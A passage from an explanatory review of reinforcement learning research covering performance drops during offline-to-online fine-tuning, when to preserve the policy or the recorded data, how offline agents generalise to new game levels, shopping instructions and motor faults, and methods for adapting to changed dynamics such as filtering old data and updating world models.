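Imitating the recordings also restrains the policy, but it requires keeping them. An agent trained with a strong imitation term that faded to zero dropped by 11 points on kitchen-partial and finished at 99% success. On antmaze-large-play, it dropped by 31 points and finished at 85%. ANCHOR did better there, probably because the pre-trained policy already moves the robot toward the goal, while many of the recordings show it going elsewhere. The agents also used different schedules for the critic's penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation.

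ANCHOR took about 3.2 hours of online training per task, almost the same as WSRL and somewhat more than the 2.75 hours for CQL. Choosing its settings could take longer. Cho and colleagues picked the best of 18 configurations for each task. Trying each one once for 400,000 steps would take 7.2 million steps, or 200 hours on a robot that makes ten decisions per second. Moderate changes to the settings made little difference in their tests, so a full search may not be necessary, but someone still has to choose a schedule before seeing how fine-tuning goes.

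ANCHOR also needs a pre-trained policy whose behaviour is worth preserving. On relocate-binary, where a simulated hand moves a ball, the pre-trained policy almost never succeeded, and ANCHOR and every other method tested without recordings stayed near zero. In antmaze-ultra-diverse, a larger AntMaze, ANCHOR finished below its starting level.

### Does a warm-up prevent the drop?

The WSRL researchers call the warm-up crucial. Cho and colleagues say it does not reliably prevent early collapse. They varied its length on four tasks, and no length prevented it on all four.

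Much of the conflict arises because the groups measured different things. The WSRL researchers mainly studied how fast agents learned and how well they finished. When they removed the warm-up in three environments, performance got worse or varied much more between runs. They also tested their agents every 2,000 steps early in fine-tuning. WSRL's performance dropped there too, but it recovered much faster than that of CQL and Cal-QL. The researchers think some drop is probably unavoidable without the recordings, so they aim for a quick recovery.

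Cho and colleagues measured the drop and found that WSRL agents lost most of their initial success on average, but still finished second only to ANCHOR. Both groups therefore found that the performance of WSRL agents drops and then recovers well.

The choice of task also matters. The evidence that a warm-up steadies the critic's values comes from antmaze-large-play. In the table above, WSRL lost the smallest share of its initial success on the two AntMaze tasks and about nine-tenths of it in Kitchen. The AntMaze recordings cover most of the maze, so the states the policy visits during the warm-up probably resemble those the critic was trained on. Kitchen's human demonstrations cover a much narrower range of states. This difference may explain the results, but neither group varied coverage while keeping the task the same.

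The training rules used after the warm-up also matter. When the WSRL researchers gave Cal-QL the same warm-up but kept its pessimistic penalty, it learned much more slowly than SAC. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, all the main methods had 5,000 warm-up steps, but CQL still lost almost all its initial success. ANCHOR also had this warm-up, so its small drop comes from the warm-up combined with a restraint on the policy.

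Freezing the policy for longer does not prevent the drop. In the WSRL experiments, the policy stayed fixed for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic learned, and performance still dropped once the policy started learning again. During the freeze, the critic learns only about the old policy's behaviour, so it still has to estimate the value of unfamiliar actions when the policy begins to change.

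### Whether to keep the policy or the data

Li and colleagues, in the study of three regimes, propose a rule for choosing between these remedies. They begin by splitting the best performance an agent reaches into three parts:

best performance = prior + stability + plasticity

The prior is the average return of the pre-trained policy or of the dataset, whichever is higher. Stability is the lowest performance during fine-tuning minus the prior, so it is zero or negative. Plasticity is the gap between the lowest and highest performance.

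The door-opening robot from earlier starts at 70%, falls to 5% and rises to 98%. If 60% of its recorded attempts succeeded, the prior is 70, stability is −65 and plasticity is 93, which add up to 98. The equation is true by definition, because the lowest point cancels out. It can't be used to predict results, but it separates two ways to reach a good one, which are losing less in the drop and gaining more afterwards.

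Stability equals the initial drop only if the policy is at least as good as the data. If every recorded attempt succeeds but the policy succeeds only 1% of the time, stability is −99 or lower, even if fine-tuning does not make the policy worse.

The prediction depends on how the two candidates for the prior, the policy and the data, compare. In what Li and colleagues call the superior regime, the policy is clearly better than the data, so fine-tuning should preserve the policy. In the inferior regime, the data are clearly better, so fine-tuning should preserve the data. In the comparable regime, the two are about equal, so the choice should matter little.

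They tested this on 21 D4RL datasets. They pre-trained agents on each dataset with Cal-QL, ReBRAC and behaviour cloning, which gave 63 settings, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. To preserve the policy, they used either a 5,000-step warm-up or the offline algorithm's own regularisation. To preserve the data, they drew half of each batch from the offline dataset, with or without resetting the networks to random weights; the version with the reset is essentially RLPD. In each setting, they compared the better policy-preserving method with the better data-preserving method.

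| Result after fine-tuning | Policy better than data | About equal | Data better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the policy worked better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Preserving the data worked better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 settings and off by one category in 15, and in 3 the opposite choice worked better. Always preserving the policy would have been right in only 27 settings, so comparing returns adds information. It adds little when the policy and the data are about equal. The rule was right in only two of those eight settings, though most of the differences there were small.

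The rule's score depends on how "about equal" is defined. The main analysis used a margin of 0.05 on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance. With no margin, the rule was right in 46 settings, and with a margin of 0.1 it was right in 37.

The rule also does not fully determine which method to use, because Li and colleagues picked the better method of each pair after seeing the results. When the policy was better than the data, the warm-up did better than the offline restraint in 27 of 32 settings. The restraint did better only when the policy was already close to optimal. When the data were better than the policy, resetting the networks helped in only 13 of 23 settings.

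### Two tasks where the best method differs

WSRL does much better than RLPD on antmaze-large-play but much worse on relocate-binary. On antmaze-large-play, only 10.5% of the recorded journeys reached the goal, while the Cal-QL policy reached it 24.7% of the time. The policy had combined parts of different journeys into a better route. WSRL starts with that policy, while RLPD has to learn the route from recordings that mostly don't reach the goal.

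On relocate-binary, all 36 recorded attempts succeeded, but the Cal-QL policy succeeded only 1% of the time. A warm-up with this policy would collect thousands of steps, nearly all from failed attempts. RLPD trains on successful attempts in every batch, so its critic learns from the reward from the beginning. Nakamoto and colleagues' results support this explanation, because Cal-QL agents that kept training on the recordings improved from 3% to 98% on the same task.

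The regime depends on both the dataset and the policy, so a different pre-training algorithm can change it. On antmaze-large-play, behaviour cloning produced a policy that never reached the goal, so the recordings were the better source. On kitchen-partial, the Cal-QL policy averaged 0.76, above the recordings' 0.59, while the ReBRAC policy averaged only 0.13.

### What protection costs in later performance

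The 45 correct predictions are about performance near the end of fine-tuning, so they do not show which method has the smallest drop. Li and colleagues also report the lowest and highest performance, so the methods' drops can be compared in the 32 settings where the policy was better than the data. The table gives averages relative to the pre-trained policy, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Added to plain online fine-tuning | Lowest point in the first 50,000 steps | Highest point in 500,000 steps |
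|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −35 | +43 |
| Warm-up | −33 | +47 |
| Offline restraint | −16 | +32 |
| Half of each batch from the recordings | −29 | +42 |
| The same, with networks reset | −62 | +40 |
| Offline restraint and recordings | −7 | +27 |

The two methods with the smallest drops also gained the least. Combining the offline restraint with the recordings cut the drop from 35 points to 7, but it also made the best performance 16 points lower than with plain fine-tuning. Results in individual settings varied widely around these averages, so a particular robot could have a very different result.

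The warm-up hardly changed the drop, as Cho and colleagues found, but the agents that used it then gained the most, as the WSRL researchers would expect. These agents updated the critic once per step, while WSRL updates it four times, so the result may understate what the full method can do.

When the data were better than the policy, preserving the policy led to worse performance. The best performance with a warm-up was on average 18 points below the average return in the recordings, compared with 10 points above it with a reset and half of each batch from the recordings. After only 50,000 steps, however, the offline restraint combined with the recordings was slightly ahead, so an engineer who can run only a short period of fine-tuning may be better off without the reset.

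### Measuring the starting point

To apply the rule, an engineer needs the average return of the recorded episodes and the average return of the pre-trained policy. The first can come from the dataset if it includes rewards. The second requires running the policy in the environment before fine-tuning.

A few runs may not be enough to tell whether a policy succeeds more often than the recordings. If a policy succeeds 25% of the time, its measured success rate over 20 attempts has a standard error of about 10 points, too large to distinguish it reliably from recordings that succeed 10% of the time. With 100 attempts, the standard error falls to about 4 points. Closer success rates take even more attempts to distinguish, but the choice between the policy and the recordings also matters less then.

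The critic's estimates cannot replace these runs. When Li and colleagues used Q-values to sort the settings into regimes, the prediction was right in 51% of cases and the opposite of the result in 30%. For the tasks with sparse rewards, they also tried measures of partial progress, such as the distance to the goal in AntMaze. Those were right in 65% of cases, compared with 78% for the actual returns.

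The same trial runs can help choose which of several policies to fine-tune. On kitchen-partial, an engineer who had trained only the ReBRAC policy would conclude that the recordings were the better source, while one who also had the Cal-QL policy could start from 0.76. Active selection would give every candidate a few runs, drop the clearly weak ones, and use the remaining runs to compare those that are close. Twenty attempts per candidate would be enough to distinguish 0.76 from 0.13. With three candidates and episodes of 280 steps, this would take 16,800 steps, about 4% of a 400,000-step budget.

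Early scores are a less reliable guide when candidates score similarly, because a policy with slightly lower success but more varied behaviour may improve more. A short fine-tuning trial of each candidate could reveal this, but it would take more steps and risk a drop in the robot's performance each time.

The table lists what each remedy needs and how it affected performance. The rows come from different experiments, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

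| Remedy | What it needs during fine-tuning | Early performance | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced replay with a pessimistic ensemble | Recordings, a ratio network and several pre-trained agents | More stable than plain SAC fine-tuning | Better than the compared methods in most locomotion tasks |
| RLPD | Recordings, preferably with successful attempts | Starts from random behaviour | Strong, especially when the data are better than the policy |
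| Cal-QL | Recordings and estimates of their returns | No drop in the narrow AntMaze test; a large drop without recordings | Average score of 90 on 11 tasks with recordings |
| WSRL | A useful pre-trained policy and 5,000 warm-up steps | Often a large drop, then a quick recovery | Average success of 84% on six tasks |
| Jump Start with gradual exploration | The frozen policy and online estimates of performance | Smaller drop than existing methods | Fast improvement in Wang, White and White's tests |
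| ANCHOR | A useful pre-trained policy and a schedule for the penalty | Average drop of 12 points on six tasks | Average success of 96% on the same tasks |
| Offline restraint with recordings | Recordings and the offline algorithm | Average drop of 7 points when the policy is better than the data | Smallest gain in the same settings |

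## Does a pre-trained agent work in a changed environment without further training?

An agent whose weights stay fixed after offline training avoids the initial drop seen in fine-tuning, but it can still perform badly from the first step. Park and colleagues found that offline agents often fail in unfamiliar states even when the environment is unchanged, and a changed environment produces many more unfamiliar states.

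The usual measure of this problem is the generalisation gap, which is an agent's performance in its training environments minus its performance in environments it has never seen. If a robot opens 90% of the doors it trained on and 60% of new doors, its gap is 30 percentage points. A small gap does not always mean the agent performs well, since a robot that opens only 10% of each kind has a gap of zero.

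### Many recordings or many environments

Suppose an engineer can record 1,000 attempts at opening doors, either 100 at each of ten doors or one at each of 1,000. With ten doors, the agent can succeed by memorising that the red door has its handle on the left, and this rule would still hold in another 100 recordings of the red door. With 1,000 doors, colour no longer predicts where the handle is, so the agent has to learn to look for it.

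A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Take a fixed policy that succeeds 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points between doors. If someone tests it m times on each of n randomly chosen doors, the variance of the measured success rate is

B/n + W/(nm)

where B is the variance between doors (0.09 here) and W is the average variance from luck at a single door (0.16). With ten doors and 100 attempts each, the measured rate will typically be off by 9.6 points. With 1,000 doors and one attempt each, it will be off by 1.6 points. Unlimited attempts at the same ten doors would only reduce the error from 9.6 to 9.5 points. A policy trained on those ten doors is a harder case still, since training favours whatever works on them.

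### Offline agents on new game levels

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested this on all sixteen Procgen games. For each game, they trained an expert on 200 levels for 25 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online algorithm. They then recorded a million transitions of the expert's play on those levels. A second dataset combined equal amounts of play from the expert and from an earlier version that performed about half as well.

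They trained six kinds of offline agent on these recordings. Three used offline RL: CQL, IQL and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions similar to those in the data. One used plain behaviour cloning. The other two were transformers, networks that take in a sequence of recent states and actions. One transformer imitated the recordings, and the other, the Decision Transformer, was also given the return it should aim for. The researchers chose each method's settings by running agents on the training levels and 50 validation levels, then tested the final agents on new levels.

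Behaviour cloning did best overall. With expert data, it had the highest average return on new levels in 12 of the 16 games. With mixed data, where offline RL would normally have an advantage, behaviour cloning still had the highest return in nine. Offline RL had the highest return in the same four games with both kinds of data: Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot. The table gives average returns for agents trained on expert data in six of the games.

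| Game | Cloning, training levels | Cloning, new levels | CQL, training levels | CQL, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 7.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Climber | 8.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Miner | 12.4 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| CoinRun | 9.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Bossfight | 7.2 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Starpilot | 20.9 | 17.7 | 26.4 | 22.4 |

In Climber, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels is 0.9 for CQL and 3.4 for cloning, yet cloning scores far higher on new levels. CQL's gap is small because it barely learned the training levels. This happened in several games, so a large part of offline RL's disadvantage comes from difficulty learning many levels at once. Mediratta and colleagues found that all the methods had similar gaps on average when trained on the mixed data. Cloning scored higher on new levels in that case mainly because it scored higher on the training levels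 too.

To check their implementations, the researchers also trained and tested agents on a single level. With mixed data, offline RL then matched or beat cloning in most games, as earlier studies would predict, although it had done poorly on 200 levels with the same code. The researchers also note that cloning again beat offline RL on a much larger dataset from NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for every game.

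On average, PPO did better than the offline methods on both the training levels and new ones. But it learned from 25 million transitions of its own experience, including its early mistakes, while the offline agents had a million transitions from one or two finished policies. The comparison therefore shows how much performance an engineer gives up by using this kind of dataset, but not that offline learning would do worse with the same experience.

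### More transitions and more levels

Mediratta and colleagues then varied the amount of data and the number of levels separately. Increasing the expert data from one million to ten million transitions, still from 200 levels, improved returns slightly on both training and new levels and left the gap between them almost unchanged. When they kept the dataset at one million transitions and increased the number of levels from 200 to as many as 100,000, returns on the training levels changed little, but returns on new levels rose for every method.

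This is the pattern the door example predicts, but the second experiment changed more than the dataset's variety. The researchers trained a new PPO expert for each number of levels. An expert trained on 100,000 levels may play more generally than one trained on 200, so some of the improvement could come from imitating a better expert. A million transitions across 100,000 levels is also only ten per level, too few for a full episode in most games, so many of the levels were probably missing from the data.

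More varied behaviour did not have the same benefit. When Mediratta and colleagues sampled up to ten million transitions from the whole record of PPO's training, every method did very badly, even on the training levels. Scores were close to zero or below, where zero is roughly the score of an agent that cannot see the screen. They suggest that such a sparse sample misses too many states. That may not be the full explanation, since the record ends with expert play and even an agent that imitates the average behaviour in the record should do better than one that cannot see the screen.

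### New instructions in an online shop

The other test used WebShop, a simulated shopping site with more than a million products. The agent receives an instruction, such as one for white, water-resistant bluetooth speakers under $50, and has to find, customise and buy a suitable item. The site always works the same way, but the starting page and the purchases that earn a reward depend on the instruction. The agents learned from human demonstrations for 398 instructions and were tested on 500 new ones. A separate pre-trained network generated the search queries, so the test covered only what the agents clicked on afterwards.

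The researchers tested cloning, BCQ and CQL, since the other methods would have needed substantial changes. Cloning had the highest average score on both training and new instructions. BCQ bought exactly the right item slightly more often than cloning on the training instructions, but cloning did so most often on new ones. With longer training, all three methods improved on the training instructions and got worse on new ones.

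They also trained agents on between 100 and 10,000 recordings from an imitation policy. Here more recordings also meant more instructions. Performance increased up to about 500 recordings and then changed little, so adding variety eventually stopped helping much. One likely reason is that the recordings' average reward was just under 6 out of 10 regardless of how many were used, and a clone can't easily do much better than the behaviour it copies.

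### Is pessimism to blame?

Mediratta and colleagues suspect that offline RL does worse than cloning because it avoids actions missing from its data. They argue that this leads to poor default behaviour in an unfamiliar level, whereas cloning can pick the action that suited the most similar training state. They did not test this explanation. It also doesn't easily account for CQL's poor results on the training levels of games like Climber, where the states are much more familiar.

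Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than its structure. Their example is a two-jointed arm that must move its hand to the centre of a circle. The shoulder can be anywhere on the circle, and rotating the whole scene does not change the best torques. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and must also work in all the others.

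As with actions A and B earlier, subtracting the same amount from every value does not change which action the policy picks. If pessimism subtracts the same large amount in all four positions, the values also stay independent of the angle. If it subtracts small amounts that differ between positions, perhaps because one position has more recordings, the network learns values that depend on the angle and may then rank the actions wrongly at an angle between two training positions.

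Weltevrede and colleagues prove two results for infinitely wide networks that learn from a given set of pessimistic values, in cases where the policy already acts optimally in the training environments. First, if the values respect the symmetry and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the policy will with high probability be optimal in the new environments, however pessimistic the values are. Second, in some problems, mildly pessimistic values that break the symmetry are certain to give a policy that is suboptimal in the new environments, while far more pessimistic values that respect the symmetry give an optimal one.

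Experiments with ordinary networks agreed with the theory. The table gives average returns over 50 runs at new shoulder positions. The best possible return is about 1.

| Largest amount subtracted from a value | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

In offline RL, the agent's learned values may not be symmetric, because the pessimism depends on what the dataset contains. The researchers therefore trained IQL on recordings from one shoulder position and used 90-degree rotations to show it the other three. The usual method is to add the rotated copies to the training data. Another is a consistency loss, which penalises the policy for giving different outputs for a scene and its rotated copy, whether or not those outputs are good. With mixed-quality recordings, the average return at new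 positions was 0.34 without rotations, 0.68 with the added copies, and 0.96 with the consistency loss. With expert data, both methods worked well.

These results weaken the explanation that caution itself prevents generalisation, but they don't change the Procgen measurements. They may help explain those measurements, since 200 levels with uneven coverage would tend to produce uneven pessimism. Nobody has tested that, and the remedy may not transfer easily. An engineer can rotate a picture of an arm because the symmetry is known in advance, but no known transformation turns one Heist level into another. The results also don't explain why IQL, which has no explicit penalty on unfamiliar actions, also performed worse than cloning.

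### What a guarantee can promise

*Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2024) also treats pessimism as helpful. It proposes two approaches to learning a policy that works in new environments without further training (zero-shot generalisation). One searches for the policy that does best across the training environments, and the other improves a policy gradually, as PPO does. The paper proves that both find a near-optimal policy, both in general environments and in a simpler class where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features.

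The follow-up, *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), builds pessimism into both methods. According to Weltevrede and colleagues, in its setting the agent always starts in the same state and cannot observe which environment it is in, although the environment affects both rewards and transitions.

That second assumption limits what "near-optimal" can mean. Suppose the goal is on the left in half of all mazes and on the right in the other half, and nothing visible shows which. No fixed choice succeeds more than half the time, so a policy that always goes left is optimal on average but fails in every maze where the goal is on the right. Guarantees like this also require the new environments to come from the same distribution as the training ones, so they do not cover a kind of change that was absent from training, such as a broken motor.

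### Comparing scores with chance

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that a generalisation gap is hard to interpret without knowing how well an agent would do by acting at random. He measured this random performance in eight Procgen games and compared it with that of PPO agents trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels, with six runs per game.

In Heist, where the agent earns 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, the trained agents completed about 29% of new levels, no better than the roughly 32% completed by random play. With three times as many training steps and a somewhat different training setup, the average return on training levels rose to 6.9, well above the floor of 3.5. The return on new levels was 3.0, still about the same as random play. The gap of 3.9 therefore reflects fairly good performance on the training levels and no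 measurable skill on new ones.

The score also depends on how the agent picks its actions. The tester can either draw each action at random from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, the same networks scored 5.9 on new levels with random draws and 0.6 with the most likely action, while chance performance was 1.2. In Fruitbot, taking the most likely action worked better. Keshari suggests that a policy that gives several actions similar probabilities may get stuck repeating a failing move if it always takes the most likely one, although he did not isolate the cause.

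He also examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven drew actions at random for agents of this kind. Nine of the eleven did not set this explicitly when testing.

Cloning's lead over CQL in Heist is poor evidence that cloning generalises there, because both may be below chance. With expert data, all six of Mediratta's methods scored between 0.4 and 2.4 on new Heist levels, below Keshari's floor of 3.15, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different levels and testing code. Part of the lead could even come from how actions were chosen, if the cloned policy sampled its actions and CQL always took its top-rated one.

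The critique weakens the overall ranking much less. In Miner, cloning scored 7.9, far above the floor of 1.2, and in CoinRun every method scored at least 7 against a floor of 3.3. Keshari tested only online agents, most of them trained for less time than usual, so a floor for the offline agents still has to be measured on their own levels with their own code.

### When a motor weakens

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) changed how a robot's body responds, rather than the layout and appearance of the task, as new game levels do. They trained agents with BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on D4RL recordings of three simulated robots, then multiplied each motor's torque by a factor that stayed the same throughout an episode. Motors could be up to 30% too weak or too strong for Hopper and HalfCheetah,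 and up to 50% for the four-legged Ant.

The faults were either random or chosen by a search algorithm that looked for the combination that most reduced the trained policy's return. The table averages the three methods' returns over 1,000 episodes each. Each cell shows the return without faults, with random faults and with the worst faults found.

| Robot | Expert data | Medium-expert data | Medium data |
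|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 / 1,624 / 376 | 2,289 / 1,359 / 462 | 1,733 / 1,389 / 649 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 / 7,756 / 595 | 9,756 / 7,439 / 1,817 | 5,536 / 5,103 / 3,281 |
| Ant | 4,467 / 3,090 / −1,280 | 4,323 / 3,483 / 1,459 | 3,980 / 3,247 / 1,711 |

Under the worst faults, HalfCheetah agents trained on expert data kept 6% of their normal return, while those trained on medium data kept 59%. The medium agents also did better on the other two robots. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to the broader range of states and actions in the medium and medium-expert data.

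The ranking is different with random faults. Expert data still produced the highest returns on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and medium-expert data did best on Ant. An engineer might therefore choose the medium data when planning for the worst case, but not necessarily when expecting ordinary wear.

The medium agents' robustness has another possible explanation besides coverage. They learned from a less skilled policy and ran at about half the speed on HalfCheetah, and a slower gait may tolerate a weak motor better. The same explanation could apply to the online agents. Under the worst faults on HalfCheetah, they kept an average return of 4,180, much better than offline agents trained on expert data, but they were also slower to begin with, with a return of 7,187 without faults.

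The researchers then tried to make the agents more robust by altering the recorded actions in the expert data as a faulty motor would. Random alterations gave no clear improvement. Alterations based on the worst faults ruined the agents' performance even on a robot without faults, where HalfCheetah's average return fell from 10,814 to 857.

The altered recordings failed because they kept the original outcomes. Suppose the expert commanded a torque of 1 and the robot took a good step. If a fault removes 30% of the torque, the altered recording contains a command of 0.7 followed by the same good step. An agent that copies it will command 0.7, and a motor with that fault will deliver only 0.49. To compensate, the agent would have to command about 1.43. It can only learn this from recordings in which a robot with a weak motor commanded more torque and walked well, and these are rarely available.

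Ayabe and colleagues warn that more diverse data alone may not make a policy robust, and that adding data only to widen coverage can be wasteful or even make the policy worse. The Procgen results were similar, in that more levels helped but a broad sample of PPO's training history did not. In both cases, variety helped when the data paired different situations with actions that worked in them.

### Adapting without changing the weights

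A policy that sees only the current joint angles and velocities cannot detect a weak motor. An agent that also sees its recent commands and their results could detect that a leg is moving less than expected and push harder, even though its weights stay fixed.

In-context RL aims for this kind of adaptation. It usually trains a transformer on histories of other agents learning many tasks, such as reaching targets in different places, so that the transformer can improve from one attempt to the next by reading its own history. Researchers can expand the training data by adding targets or by adding histories for each target. By the same reasoning as with the doors, an agent trained on more histories for a few targets could still memorise those targets, so adding targets should help more with reaching new ones.

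Access to history is not enough by itself for an agent to work in a changed environment. In Mediratta's expert-data tests, the transformer that imitated the recordings could see up to 30 recent steps. In Miner it scored 11.1 on training levels, close to cloning's 12.4, but only 1.5 on new levels, where cloning scored 7.9. The extra input may have given it more to memorise. It also learned from fully trained experts rather than agents that were still learning, so it had no examples of how to recover when a familiar approach stops working.

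## Can further learning adapt an agent to a changed environment?

An agent that keeps learning can correct what it learned in the old environment, but its recordings from that environment may slow the correction. Suppose a walking robot learned on dry ground that a long stride leads to a state worth 10. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the long stride is worth 9.9, and a short stride is worth 5. On oily ground, the short stride is still worth 5, but the long stride ends in a slip and is worth only 1.98.

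If half of each training batch comes from the old recordings, the critic's targets for the long stride average 5.94. The robot therefore keeps choosing the long stride and slipping, and more training on the same mixture will not help. If three-quarters of each batch comes from the old recordings, the average rises to 7.92.

Further learning can repair a gap in coverage more easily than it can adapt an agent to changed dynamics, because new experience fills the gap without contradicting the recorded data. When the dynamics change, an old transition may show an outcome that is no longer possible, so the old and new data give the critic conflicting training targets. Keeping the old data often reduces the initial drop in an unchanged environment, but it can slow the agent's adaptation when the dynamics have changed.

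Discarding all the recordings would be wasteful, though, because oil changes what happens when a foot pushes against the ground but not how a leg swings through the air. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically and finds that whether old data are informative depends on both the size of the change and the coverage of the dataset. It also points out that an earlier algorithm for combining old and new data can do worse than purely online learning when the change is large.

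### Filtering the old recordings

One approach is to keep only the old transitions that still hold. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CompFlow. It trains one flow network on the old data to predict the next state from the current state and action. A second flow network learns to move that prediction to the next state the agent observes in the new environment. The typical size of this correction is the estimated dynamics gap for that state and action.

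Many earlier methods compared the probabilities of the old and new outcomes, which fails when the two do not overlap. If a step always ended at exactly 1.00 metres and now always ends at 0.99, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, just as it would be if the robot now fell over. CompFlow estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other, in this case 0.01 metres.

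In each training batch, CompFlow keeps a fixed share of the old transitions, those with the smallest gaps. It also gives the agent a bonus for trying actions with large gaps, where the old data is least useful. A cloning term keeps the policy fairly close to the recorded actions.

Kong and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots by changing the friction, the range of the joints or the size of body parts. With three D4RL datasets per robot, this gave 27 tasks. After 40,000 steps in the changed environment, CompFlow's average return was 2,193, compared with 878 for SAC trained without the recordings. SAC trained on all the recordings with a cloning term came second, at 1,920. Three earlier methods that try to account for the dynamics gap averaged between 1,783 and 1,868, so a poor estimate of the gap may be no better than ignoring it.

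About 85% of CompFlow's lead over the best rival comes from HalfCheetah, where returns are much larger than on the other robots. On Hopper with changed friction, no method had an average return above 300. On one Walker2d task, using all the recordings gave a return of 2,973, while CompFlow reached 1,568, with large differences between runs. The best share of old data to keep also varied. Keeping 30% or 50% generally worked well, while keeping 70% often did worse on Walker2d with altered limbs but seemed to help on HalfCheetah.

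A transition can match the new dynamics and still be of little use for training. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents for an ordinary Hopper using a small dataset from that robot and a much larger one. Half of the larger dataset was random behaviour from the same robot, and the other half was expert behaviour from a Hopper with a bigger head. A filter based only on dynamics kept only random behaviour, and the resulting policy scored 39. A filter based on both dynamics and the quality of the actions kept some random and some expert behaviour, and the resulting policy scored 67.

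Their filter gives each old transition the score

0.7 × match with the new dynamics + 0.3 × advantage of the action

where the advantage is how much better the action is than the usual behaviour in that state. Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1. A poor action with a match of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.1 scores 0.66, while an excellent action with a match of 0.6 and an advantage of 1 scores 0.72, so the filter prefers the excellent action. Adding the advantage to two existing filters raised their total scores on 20 tasks with restricted joints by 16% and 19%. All this training was offline, so the results do not show how the filter would affect fine-tuning.

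*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) proposes using learned models of the new dynamics and rewards to correct old transitions instead of discarding them. An online version updates these models as new experience arrives.

### Updating a model of the environment

A value function combines what will happen after an action with how desirable that outcome is, so a change in friction can make its values wrong even if the task is the same. A world model, a network that predicts what happens next, separates the two, so the agent can correct its predictions without changing how it measures success.

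Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEPA-TTT* with a world model that works from camera images. An encoder compresses each image, a predictor estimates how a sequence of actions will change the compressed image, and a reward head estimates progress on the task. All three learn from recordings made in the original environment. After deployment, only the predictor keeps learning. It learns by comparing its prediction with the compressed version of the next image the agent observes, so it needs no reward.

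The agent chooses actions with a planner instead of a separate policy. At each decision, the planner tests 256 sequences of 25 actions in the world model, keeps the 32 with the highest predicted scores, and generates new sequences similar to them. After six rounds, the agent performs the first five actions of the chosen sequence and plans again.

In one test, a change in the controls rotated every movement by 90 degrees, so the command "east" moved the agent north. The old model would still recommend "east" for a target to the east. After enough observations, the predictor can learn that "south" now moves the agent east. The reward head's estimate of a good position is still valid.

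The researchers made two such changes to each of four simulated tasks. Each agent had 500 episodes to adapt, and they tested it every 50 episodes on the same 100 other episodes. The average best score rose from 0.267 for the frozen model to 0.678, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictor's error fell by 83% on average. The average score over the whole 500 episodes, which better reflects what a user would experience while the agent adapts, was 0.571.

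An agent that fine-tuned an ordinary policy with PPO scored only 0.307, even though it received the true reward. A similar world-model method that discards its updates after each episode scored 0.297. In a closer comparison with the same number of updates, keeping the updates gave a best score of 0.729, while resetting them gave 0.289. Most of the adaptation needed more than one episode.

The 0.678 nearly matches the frozen model's average of 0.679 in the original environments, but this is partly a coincidence, because large gains on some tasks offset incomplete recovery on others. On a block-pushing task, the adapted agents scored 0.49 and 0.62, well above the frozen model's original 0.27. On a task with a two-jointed arm, they scored only 0.76 and 0.69, compared with almost 1.0 before the change. Extra training in the unchanged environments made little difference on average, so the gains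 after a change come mainly from adapting to it.

The method depends on the encoder and reward head staying valid, so it is not designed for changes in reward or appearance. Zhang and colleagues tested only one lasting change at a time and did not check whether an agent that had adapted to the rotated controls could still use the original ones.

### How broad the new data must be

A world model can also serve as a practice environment for an existing policy. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a 19-kilogram two-legged robot that had to carry 15 kilograms or walk on oil. They trained a policy and a world model together in a simulator, then updated the model with about 30 minutes of data from the real robot in each new condition. They then fine-tuned the policy with PPO entirely inside the updated model.

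Any error in the model can throw off this kind of training. One model, trained on data from a single policy, predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy fell at once in the simulator. The training data had too few examples of what happens when a robot moves differently.

They therefore varied the number of policies that collected the data, while keeping the total at 40,000 transitions. The policies were saved copies from different stages of training, so the data contained varied ways of walking but came from policies that could still control the robot. In simulation under ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned robot's normalised return was 0.15 with one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320.

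PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, so the robot stays close to its original behaviour during a short period of fine-tuning. The model only has to be accurate near that behaviour, so the data do not need to cover every possible movement. Leaving out wild movements that the new policy will never use also makes data collection safer. For the real robot, the researchers used only 20 policies and did not test how many were needed.

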